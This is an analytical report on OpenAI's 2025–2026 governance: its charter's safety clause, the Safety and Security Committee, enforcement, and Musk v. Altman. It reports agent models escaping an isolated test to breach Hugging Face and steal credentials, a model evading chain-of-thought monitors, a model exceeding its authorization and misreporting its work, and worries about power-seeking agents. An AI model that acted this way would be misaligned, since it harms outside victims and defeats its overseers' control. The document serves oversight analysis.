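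The charter provision may be open to legal challenge. Section 365, which requires directors to balance three interests, makes no exception for charters, and section 361 gives the PBC rules priority where they differ from the rest of the corporation law. A stockholder could therefore argue that no charter can excuse directors from part of the balancing. OpenAI could reply that the statute doesn't rank the three interests, so a charter may tell directors how to weigh them on a particular subject.

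This argument would rarely matter after a cautious decision, because the law already protects PBC directors who choose safety. It would matter more after a reckless decision, because directors accused of ignoring the clause could answer that the statute entitled them to weigh stockholders' financial interests.

### Applying the clause to a delay

In the earlier example of a three-month delay costing $2 billion, an ordinary PBC's board could lawfully choose to delay or to release on schedule. OpenAI's directors may not treat the $2 billion loss to stockholders as a reason to release on schedule. Read literally, the ban also covers the Foundation's own loss, since the Foundation is a stockholder.

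But the clause requires directors to choose whatever serves the mission best, even if it isn't the safest course. A director could argue that the $2 billion would serve the mission by buying the computing power OpenAI needs to stay ahead of less careful rivals. OpenAI gave this argument some support when it wrote in its Charter that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective. A court would struggle to tell that reasoning from an ordinary concern for revenue, because both rely on the same sales forecast.

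The clause probably has its clearest effect on what directors can put in writing. Minutes in which the board weighed lost earnings against a risk to the public would help to show that directors at an ordinary PBC had done their job, but at OpenAI the same minutes would be evidence of a breach. Executives who want to launch a product therefore can't use lost earnings, the most obvious argument, and some launches won't have another good one.

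The clause is harder to apply when people disagree about whether an issue concerns safety. Suppose OpenAI wants to make ChatGPT warmer and more agreeable. The sales team expects this to bring in an extra $2 billion a year in subscriptions, while psychologists on the staff worry that some lonely users will come to depend on it. The board must ignore what the subscriptions are worth to stockholders if this is a safety issue, but may take that money into account if it is ordinary product design.

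The agreements don't define "safety and security issues". The psychologists could point to paragraph 12 of the memorandum, where OpenAI promises to keep reducing risks to teenagers and others, and to the attorneys general's letter about the deaths. The sales team could reply that the SSC oversees safety processes for "model development and deployment", and that this phrase fits dangerous capabilities and stolen models better than a chatbot's tone. The psychologists seem to have the stronger argument, given the attorneys general's concerns when they negotiated the deal, but a board could defend either view.

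The SSC could settle the question by taking up the issue, because the clause covers every decision its members make in that role. If nobody tells the committee, the PBC's managers and board will in practice decide what kind of issue it is. If they call it product design, the lenient standard in section 365 protects whatever they do next. This gives managers some control over when the strict duty applies. OpenAI's directors complained in 2023 that they couldn't rely on management to keep them informed.

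Similar disputes could arise over a military contract or a lobbying campaign. Not For Private Gain regretted that the clause did not explicitly cover lobbying. In a review of the deal's first ten months, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked whether the SSC had examined OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The group also found that OpenAI had neither publicly explained how it interpreted "safety and security" nor released the contract that gives the committee its right of approval.

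### What the nonprofit gave up and what it kept

| | Capped-profit company, 2019–2025 | OpenAI PBC, from October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on ordinary business decisions | Mission before profit | Balance three interests |
| Duty on safety and security | Mission before profit | Mission only |
| Who runs the business | The nonprofit's board, through a company it owned | A PBC board that the Foundation appoints |
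| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | Reportedly about 2%, plus everything above the caps | 26%, plus a warrant |
| Control of AGI technology | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right beyond safety approvals |
| Public report on the mission | No such commitment to the attorneys general | At least once a year |

The biggest legal loss is the duty to put the mission first in every decision. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the for-profit's investor agreement, applied that duty to pricing, lobbying and partnerships whether or not they counted as "safety" matters. Whether the mission comes first now depends on that classification.

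The nonprofit's biggest financial loss was the removal of the caps on investors' profits. Altman defended the change in his May 2025 letter to employees, writing that the caps had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Lovely found this odd, because investors had little reason to fight the caps unless they thought OpenAI might reach them. His point is fair for the earliest investors but weaker for later ones, whose caps OpenAI had expected to set lower.

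Whether the nonprofit made a good trade depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. At the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, a 2% interest would have been worth $10 billion, while the Foundation received a stake worth $130 billion. But the nonprofit would have received more under the old caps in the scenario they were designed for. Using an economist's estimates of what AGI could be worth, Lovely considered a case in which OpenAI reached $30.9 trillion. Under the caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that and the nonprofit the overwhelming majority, which is at least $15 trillion. A 26% stake would be worth about $8 trillion before any dilution, plus whatever the warrant added.

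These figures are very speculative, but they show that the nonprofit traded much of its claim on the extreme outcome for far more money in ordinary ones. Transformer reports that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. Not For Private Gain raised a different concern about the warrant. It pays only if the share price multiplies within a fixed period, which gives a financial reason to prefer speed to the Foundation, whose board supplies the members of the SSC.

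The nonprofit did gain some things besides money. The PBC must give it staff, models and research free of charge to support the mission, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The PBC must also report to the public every year, which is more than Delaware law requires. State officials can enforce specific promises that OpenAI made. Not For Private Gain, which still considered the conversion contrary to the charitable mission, called the result "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan.

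### The critics' case and the replies

In October 2025, eight of the Foundation's nine directors also sat on the PBC's board. A year later, after several appointments, nine of eleven did. The Foundation's board can replace PBC directors who neglect the mission, but most of its members are PBC directors themselves. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the for-profit. This overstates the history, since the nonprofit's board did fire Altman in 2023, though it had to take him back.

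Not For Private Gain argued that if most Foundation directors are loyal mainly to the PBC, the Class N stock protects them from large investors such as Microsoft but does little for the public. The group cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had considered giving the nonprofit special voting rights in early 2025 to defend against a takeover bid by Musk.

OpenAI says it gave the Foundation and PBC boards overlapping members "to avoid fragmented governance". The attorneys general accepted the overlap on conditions. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties, which the PBC's own chief compliance officer helps to provide. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee quoted in Obsolete, thought the overlap was less serious than it looked because the Foundation's directors still owe the mission a duty that the attorneys general can enforce.

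This point has some merit. One group of people already oversaw both the charity and the business before the conversion. But most of them now have a second job with a weaker duty to the mission. Training will mainly help directors who want to keep the two jobs separate.

The directors' outside interests are a related problem. The PBC's board must have a majority of independent members, but the board itself decides who is independent. Lovely doubted the independence of four of the eight original PBC directors. Altman didn't qualify because he was an employee, and the businesses of Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi were customers of OpenAI or stood to gain from its growth. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the deal, when Altman and D'Angelo held personal stakes in that company.

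Critics have emphasized a change in the mission's wording, but their case here is weaker. OpenAI's tax form for 2022 gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity". The form for 2024, which became public in November 2025, dropped "safely" along with most of the rest of the statement. Alnoor Ebrahim, writing for the Fletcher School, took this as a sign that OpenAI was putting profit ahead of safety, and argued that it would be hard to hold either board accountable for a goal the mission doesn't mention.

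But OpenAI had added "safely" only in 2022, according to *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026), which compared every year's tax form. Earlier versions had mentioned "safe AI technology" from the start. The nonprofit's certificate of incorporation already stated its purpose as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", without the word "safely". Not For Private Gain (2025) dates that wording to April 2020, and the new tax form matches it. Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that its words changed "to serve the same goal".

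Ebrahim's worry has some basis in other documents. The 2023 investor agreement described the mission as ensuring that "safe" AGI is developed, and the PBC's stated mission omits that word. But the PBC's charter now has the safety-only clause, which gives the boards a more specific obligation than the word "safely" on the tax form did.

Both attorneys general defended the deal as putting safety first. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's Bonta said his office had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". Delaware's Jennings said OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security".

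A stock-market listing would put more pressure on those terms. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork to go public in June 2026, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights would survive a listing. The PBC can't materially reduce the Class N rights without the Foundation's consent and 21 days' notice to California, but most of the directors voting on that consent would also sit on the PBC's board.

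## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and its record

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the most immediate power of any part of the OpenAI Foundation, because it can hold back a single model without replacing any of the PBC's directors. Its chair has testified that it formally asked for two delays, though the public doesn't know which models were affected or how long they were delayed.

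### Origins and members

OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 and put Altman in charge of it. Roth reports in *OpenAI has a new safety team* that the directors Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman joined him, and that the committee's job was to make recommendations. Altman was therefore helping to advise the board on the safety of his own company's products.

That arrangement lasted less than four months. In September 2024 the committee became an independent oversight committee of the board, with authority to delay launches. Peters reported in The Verge that the committee had itself recommended the change after a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University became chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency, joined them. Altman was no longer a member. Company leaders would brief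 the four members on the safety evaluations for each major release.

The committee was independent of management but had ties to the business. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman all joined the PBC's board when OpenAI converted in October 2025; Kolter was the only member who did not. D'Angelo also runs Quora, whose chatbot platform Poe is a major OpenAI customer, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). In principle, the safety-only clause reduces the conflict because it binds these directors in both roles. In September 2026, Paul Christiano became the second committee member without a vote on the PBC's board.

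### Powers under the California memorandum

Paragraph 9 of the California Attorney General's memorandum describes the committee's general role, which comes from a resolution the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024. The SSC oversees and reviews safety and security "processes and practices" in both model development and deployment. The right to review does not by itself include a right to stop training or a release.

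The same paragraph requires the Foundation and the PBC to sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions. They need a contract because the SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board and can't ordinarily give orders to a different corporation. The attorney general receives the contract and any material amendments, but OpenAI has not published it.

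It's hard to tell how far the approval right extends without the text of the contract. The memorandum describes the right as "consistent with current practice" before the conversion, so its scope depends partly on what the committee was already doing in its first year. A reader would need both the contract and knowledge of how the committee has operated to determine whether the SSC must approve a large training run.

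Paragraph 10 lets Kolter attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees. He receives everything the directors regularly receive, and anything else they get about AI safety. These rights stop the board from discussing a safety problem without him. They don't help if managers withhold information from the board itself, as the directors of 2023 said Altman had done.

The SSC's strongest power, in paragraph 11, is to require "mitigation measures", up to and including halting a release, even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release. If the committee were bound by those thresholds, which the company writes, managers could argue that a model had passed its tests and that the committee had nothing left to decide. The Foundation must also tell California's attorney general before it materially changes the SSC's authority.

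Kolter reads the committee's remit broadly. "Very much we're not just talking about existential concerns here," he told the Associated Press in an interview that Fortune (2025) carried. The story's examples of what the panel could stop include a system that helps someone build weapons of mass destruction and a chatbot that harms its users' mental health. Kolter would apparently agree with the psychologists that the warmer, more habit-forming ChatGPT in the earlier example raises a safety issue for the board, but his remarks in the interview don't bind the PBC's directors.

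### How Astra reached the public

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for deciding when a model needs extra protection before staff may develop or release it. The framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity and in AI research. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

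OpenAI's staff first test a model. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, then judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The company's leaders make the decision, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees it.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was the first model to reach the Critical level. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run.

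The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Astra went on sale two days later, with tighter limits on its most advanced hacking abilities.

These three posts describe tests and security controls at length, but none mentions the SSC. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, reports that the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra's. So its members presumably approved the launch, or at least chose not to stop it. The public can't see what the Safety Advisory Group advised, whether anyone dissented, what evidence reached the SSC, how long its members had to read it, or whether they set conditions.

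OpenAI monitors its models partly by having other software read their "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. A careful committee could have approved Astra on this evidence or asked for more time. Outsiders cannot check whether the committee's members discussed these findings or which argument persuaded them.

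OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the August pauses caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that the company's new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. It gives no dollar figure.

But several things other than the SSC could explain the pauses. OpenAI's framework called for stronger security at the Critical level, and two of its models had just broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although OpenAI's post named that incident as one of two reasons for slowing down.

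### The delays Kolter described

The best evidence that the SSC uses its power is Kolter's testimony of 12 May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which he said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that "many other times" it had asked for information or more data before its final review, and that this had also delayed a model. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee exercised its authority.

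The testimony shows that the committee reviews models before release, rather than only receiving briefings, and that its questions can delay a release. Kolter testified under oath, but in a case where it helped OpenAI to show that the nonprofit had real control.

The record doesn't show how long the delays lasted. A three-day wait for a missing test result would be routine, but a three-month wait would be a serious sacrifice. The committee had held its power since September 2024, so both formal requests may predate the PBC, in which case they would be evidence about the old structure.

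The lack of pushback could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that the committee asked only for delays they could easily accept or had already expected. There is no known case in which managers wanted to launch, the SSC refused and the managers had to give way, which would be much better evidence that the committee changes decisions. The launch plans for the two delayed models would help show whether the committee changed the dates managers already had in mind.

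### The withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI said it would not release an updated model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company acted on concerns raised by its researchers. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes a statement from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done. It was better than earlier models at persisting when a task became difficult, but Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within bounds.

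Holding back a model on the eve of a conference is embarrassing, and it may have cost OpenAI sales, though probably not many, because the company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the previous week. An AI agent that exceeds its permissions is also a poor product, so a company with no public mission might have made the same choice. OpenAI also had political reasons to look careful. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and Altman had recently joined calls for the industry to slow down. He also said that month that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, because with "everything happening with safety" it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", Financial Express reported.

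None of these reports describes the SSC as taking part in the decision. The researchers' objections may have been enough to stop the model before it reached the committee, or managers may have expected the SSC to reject it, in which case the committee influenced the result without acting. If the researchers and managers would have stopped the model even without the committee, the episode is better evidence about OpenAI's staff than about its structure.

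### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure what they could do and had put them in an environment it meant to isolate from the internet. The models were running as agents, programs that take actions on their own. Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, and they did so while looking for answers to their test questions.

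Hundreds of agents took part. They copied four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and obtained some of its internal credentials. OpenAI's staff had several warnings beforehand. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using an improvised message board, and there were cases of unauthorized internet access | An internal team observed this, but the significance did not reach the leaders who later ran the incident response |
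| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the hacking test and to agents using the message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | An internal service failed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it | Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked known weaknesses |
| 7 July | The fixes were in place | Staff resumed the hacking tests |
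| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about OpenAI's own data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led to credentials that matched the ones stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the test and told Hugging Face, then went public on 21 July |

The agents found another way onto the internet on 8 July, one day after the tests resumed, and compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI took another week to realize its own models were responsible.

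The decision to resume on 7 July looks like the most serious mistake. By then the responders knew that something in the test environment had taken control of an internal service. They closed the particular holes but did not understand the wider implications. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had first treated the July incident mainly as a "security issue". That approach makes sense when an outside hacker gets in, because closing the hole usually keeps the hacker out. Here, the same kind of agents went straight back to the same kind of test, with the same reasons to look for another hole.

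The June decision exposed a different problem, the loss of information between two groups inside the company. The responders on 27 June had already connected the message board with the hacking test. Yet little more than a week later, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or did not grasp what it meant, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A part-time committee of a separate nonprofit had even less chance of hearing about it, unless someone had a clear duty to tell its chair.

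OpenAI was also already monitoring models' reasoning in many training runs, but not in these tests, where it probably would have helped. The company later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That finding was made in hindsight and used monitors OpenAI had since improved, so it may overstate how well monitoring would have worked at the time. Even so, someone had decided where the monitors would run and had left out a test that deliberately gave capable hacking models fewer safeguards.

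OpenAI's first public statement (21 July) said it was reviewing the incident "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee" (OpenAI, 2026). A spokesperson repeated this to Fortune (2026) a few days later. Fortune also reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had avoided journalists' questions about the attack. OpenAI's two statements are the main public evidence of the committee's role, and they concern the investigation after the incident. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier breaches, or whether it had any say in resuming the tests. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by 11 September, according to Сизов.

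Overseeing the review also puts the committee in an awkward position, because a full account would have to explain what the committee itself knew in May, June and early July, and whether it should have known more. OpenAI limited its technical report to technical lessons and said it was still reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and testing. California has since sued OpenAI over the incident, and the lawsuit may reveal some of the missing facts.

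### Whether the committee has what it needs

Not For Private Gain published an assessment of OpenAI's compliance in September 2026. They listed the power to halt releases among the commitments OpenAI was keeping, and called Kolter's testimony encouraging. But they doubted that the SSC had the staff, time or rules to oversee a company of OpenAI's size.

The committee's members are all part-time directors, and the coalition found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mainly to give away money and run its operations, and still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He had been asked about safety research, which nobody expects the nonprofit to do, so the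 remark may reveal less than it seems to. It was still an odd way to describe the nonprofit, because its most important remaining power is over safety.

When Kolter asks for more data about a model, employees of the PBC prepare the answer. A few analysts working for the committee could read the raw test results, talk to the people who ran the tests and notice what the company left out of its summary. Without such analysts, the SSC depends heavily on the people it supervises, though it can also learn from employees who raise concerns and from outside evaluators. Both of these channels have changed since the coalition wrote. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October and announced agreements with embedded assessors in November.

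The coalition rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with its promise to supply the nonprofit with staff and resources. The Foundation may be partly responsible, because its board makes the final decision on what support the Foundation reasonably needs. If the SSC lacks analysts, either it has not asked for them or the Foundation's board has not insisted on them.

The criticism of the Preparedness Framework is easier to verify. The version in force when OpenAI released Astra dated from April 2025, although the company had promised to review it at least once a year. That version didn't mention that OpenAI now consisted of a PBC and a separate nonprofit, or that the SSC could require safety measures.

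It also contained no specific safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before they were in place. OpenAI therefore had to work out its safeguards while Astra was waiting for release, and the SSC had no agreed standard to judge them by. The company recognized the gap, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the planned revision in August, but the coalition could find no new version before Astra went on sale.

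In May 2026, OpenAI published a second, narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and a European code of practice. According to the coalition, it leaves out the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging thresholds and the promise to stop developing a model once it becomes Critical. California can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own published frameworks, so OpenAI could face fines for breaking the weaker document while the stronger one remained only a company policy. This makes the SSC more important, because it can insist on the stronger policy even where the law doesn't require it.

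Not For Private Gain opposed OpenAI's conversion, and part of its case rests on a failure to find information. A committee with ten analysts working in secret would look much the same from outside as one with no analysts. OpenAI could answer most of these doubts by publishing the contract, the number of staff and the dates of the two delays, none of which seems likely to help a competitor or a hacker.

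### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC on 9 September 2026. He had previously worked at OpenAI, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training language models. He explained his decision the same day in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), writing that he saw "a meaningful risk" that fast progress would soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but cautioned that these were rough personal beliefs and not the output of a model.

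Christiano argued that AI may soon be able to do AI research without people, and that each improvement would then produce better and more numerous AI researchers. He thought this could lead to superintelligent systems within six months of full automation. He also argued that companies train their agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He thought recent incidents had shown that this risk was not just theoretical.

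Christiano did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion", including by slowing development where necessary. He wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices, and that he was encouraged by how seriously the other SSC members took the problem.

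The appointment answers some of the coalition's concerns. The SSC gained a specialist who has spent years studying how models might escape human control and who has no duty to the PBC's stockholders. He is probably better placed than most directors to notice a weak safety argument. He has also publicly given a high estimate of the danger, so it would be awkward for him to approve releases without much scrutiny. But he is only one more director, and the committee still needs people to do its daily work.

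Christiano also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The SSC has done badly by that standard so far, since outsiders can verify very little of what it does. They could easily see if he resigned, which gives him some leverage over OpenAI that doesn't depend on votes, though he can use it only once.

### Risks before release

A power to halt releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. The model behind most of it was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and only a small number of employees used it. OpenAI acknowledged in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

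Christiano's main worry also concerns models that have not been released. If AI systems begin to automate AI research, they will probably do so first inside the companies that build them, possibly months before customers can use them. A committee that reviews a model only when the company asks to launch it could miss the most dangerous period.

The memorandum can support a broader role for the SSC. Paragraph 9 covers model development, and the approval right extends to the PBC's "actions relating to safety and security". Starting a training run with a powerful hacking model seems to fit that description. But under paragraph 11, the committee's mitigation measures can go no further than halting a release. The PBC could therefore argue that the SSC may block a launch but not stop a training run, and the Foundation could reply that stopping a run is itself a mitigation measure, often a less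 drastic one than canceling a product. The unpublished contract may settle this.

Even with clear authority, the SSC would find training harder to oversee than releases. A launch has a date, test results and a manager who wants permission, so there is an obvious moment to ask the SSC. In the earlier example of a three-month delay, safety staff wrote to the board because a finished model was about to go on sale. On 27 June, when on-call staff let the hacking test continue, no comparable event required anyone to write to the SSC. Companies run many such tests, and someone often has to decide within hours whether to stop one.

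OpenAI may also apply a stricter standard to products than to research. Jain, quoted in Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, said the company wanted development to be safe everywhere, but that "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar". There are good reasons for this difference, since researchers sometimes need to study a model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards, but doing so safely requires much better containment than OpenAI had in July. The Preparedness Framework applies to models that only employees use, while the Frontier Governance Framework, the one that carries fines, mostly covers models released outside the company.

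Since July OpenAI has given its staff faster ways to stop a model. If a monitor raises a top-priority alert, the safety, security and research teams should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company also introduced alignment tests that an Astra model must pass before employees can use it. In September a model in training found a way onto the live internet. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days.

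Part-time directors could not respond that fast, but the SSC could approve the rules in advance. It could decide which tests may run without the usual safeguards, require staff to tell Kolter within a day when an agent breaks out of its environment, and require its own approval before similar work resumes. That last rule would have involved the committee in the decision of 7 July. In August OpenAI promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop or restart a run, but its outline of those rules gives the SSC no role.

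OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and the SSC may oversee them. If the committee does so regularly, it will see models before employees start using them for practical work, which is earlier than a launch review. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in the research stage, so a review at the end of that stage would have come too late.

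## Who can enforce OpenAI's duties

If the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) fails to act and the PBC's directors neglect OpenAI's mission to benefit all of humanity, only a few state officials, some large stockholders and, in unusual cases, a donor could sue to enforce it. Two of them have sued. Elon Musk, a donor, lost in May 2026 because he had waited too long. California's attorney general sued that November, but under laws that apply equally to companies with no public mission.

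### Who may go to court

Members of the public generally can't sue a charity for straying from its purpose. If they could, a charity meant to benefit all of humanity would have billions of potential plaintiffs and might spend much of its money on lawyers. States have their attorneys general hold charities to their purposes instead. Rob Bonta in California and Kathy Jennings in Delaware can act against the OpenAI Foundation on behalf of its beneficiaries. Bonta can also sue over the memorandum OpenAI signed with his office in October 2025.

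Everyone else can only ask the attorneys general to act. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups, has petitioned Bonta to intervene and says it helped push him to investigate OpenAI's conflicts of interest. An attorney general can refuse such requests, and may have reasons to. AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, but the state still has a lot to lose if the company shrinks or leaves.

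Anyone OpenAI injures can sue over their own injuries. Hugging Face, for example, could try to recover what the July break-in cost it. Such a case concerns the victim's losses, so the court would not need to decide whether OpenAI's directors had put the mission first.

The Foundation has the strongest formal powers. It can replace the PBC's directors without going to court, and it can enforce the contract that gives the SSC its approval right. Its 26% stake is also far above the 2% that Delaware requires for stockholders to enforce the balancing duty. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board. If the other two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, wanted the Foundation to sue that board, they would need votes from four of the nine for a majority.

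Microsoft could sue too, but it profits when OpenAI releases a model early. A smaller stockholder could make the plausible but untested argument that the 2% threshold applies only to the balancing duty, and that any stockholder can sue over a breach of the charter's safety-only clause.

### Musk v. Altman

Donors normally give up control of their money once a charity has it, but they may have a case if they gave it for a specific purpose and the charity used it for something else. Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024 and argued that he had intended the money for charitable purposes. At the 2026 trial in Oakland, he claimed that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, that Altman and Greg Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves at his expense, and that Microsoft had helped with the breach, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit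 against OpenAI*.

Musk wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal, and a court order undoing the 2025 conversion. The last two would have changed who controls OpenAI, so the case mattered even to people who had little sympathy for him.

Musk named California Attorney General Bonta in his suit against OpenAI, and in early 2025 Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him from it, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). That April, his office also declined to join the suit on Musk's side. It told Musk that he hadn't shown how the case would benefit the public and that he seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for himself, according to TechRider.ro's *Procurorul general din California refuză să se alăture procesului intentat de Musk*, a Romanian version of a Reuters story. Two months earlier, a group led by Musk had offered $97 billion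 for control of OpenAI. Musk's lawyer replied that Bonta had misunderstood the offer, and that former employees and leaders of philanthropic groups also wanted to stop the conversion.

Bonta's suspicion was reasonable, since Musk owned a competitor. But few donors without a commercial interest could pay for two years of litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft, so if the state stays out, a case like this is most likely to reach trial when the donor's motives are open to question.

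On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had the final decision. She accepted the finding immediately and dismissed all his claims.

Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Counted back from his lawsuit, the cut-off dates for those claims were August 2021 and August 2022. The third claim's cut-off was November 2021, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). A claim failed if Musk knew, or should have known, about the harm before its cut-off. OpenAI had announced its for-profit arm and Microsoft's first investment in 2019. Musk said he hadn't understood how far the company had changed until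 2023, but the jurors didn't accept this as an excuse.

Time limits on lawsuits make it hard to challenge a charity that changes gradually. In 2019 OpenAI still capped its investors' profits and its nonprofit board was in charge, so a donor who sued then would have struggled to show any harm, and the strongest evidence came years later. But by 2024 investors had put billions of dollars into a structure that Musk had not challenged in court for five years, and time limits exist partly to protect people who rely on the absence of a lawsuit.

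The ruling left the PBC in place and denied Musk any relief. It did not settle whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether anyone had breached it, or whether the 2025 conversion was lawful. Musk was right that the court had never ruled on the merits, but wrong to add that there was "no question" Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity, because the trial left that question open. The court also did not rule on what an attorney general could do about the conversion.

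Daniel Hemel, who teaches law at New York University, and John Coates of Harvard told the court they saw no problem with the for-profit arm. CBS News reports testimony that the arm had generated roughly $200 billion in value for the nonprofit. That is good evidence that the nonprofit became richer, but it doesn't show that the nonprofit kept its say over who benefits from AGI, which is what OpenAI's mission is about.

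Musk said he would appeal the charity case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. IBTimes Australia reported that promise but no actual appeal. His company xAI did appeal to the Ninth Circuit that summer, but in a separate case about trade secrets.

### The directors' outside interests

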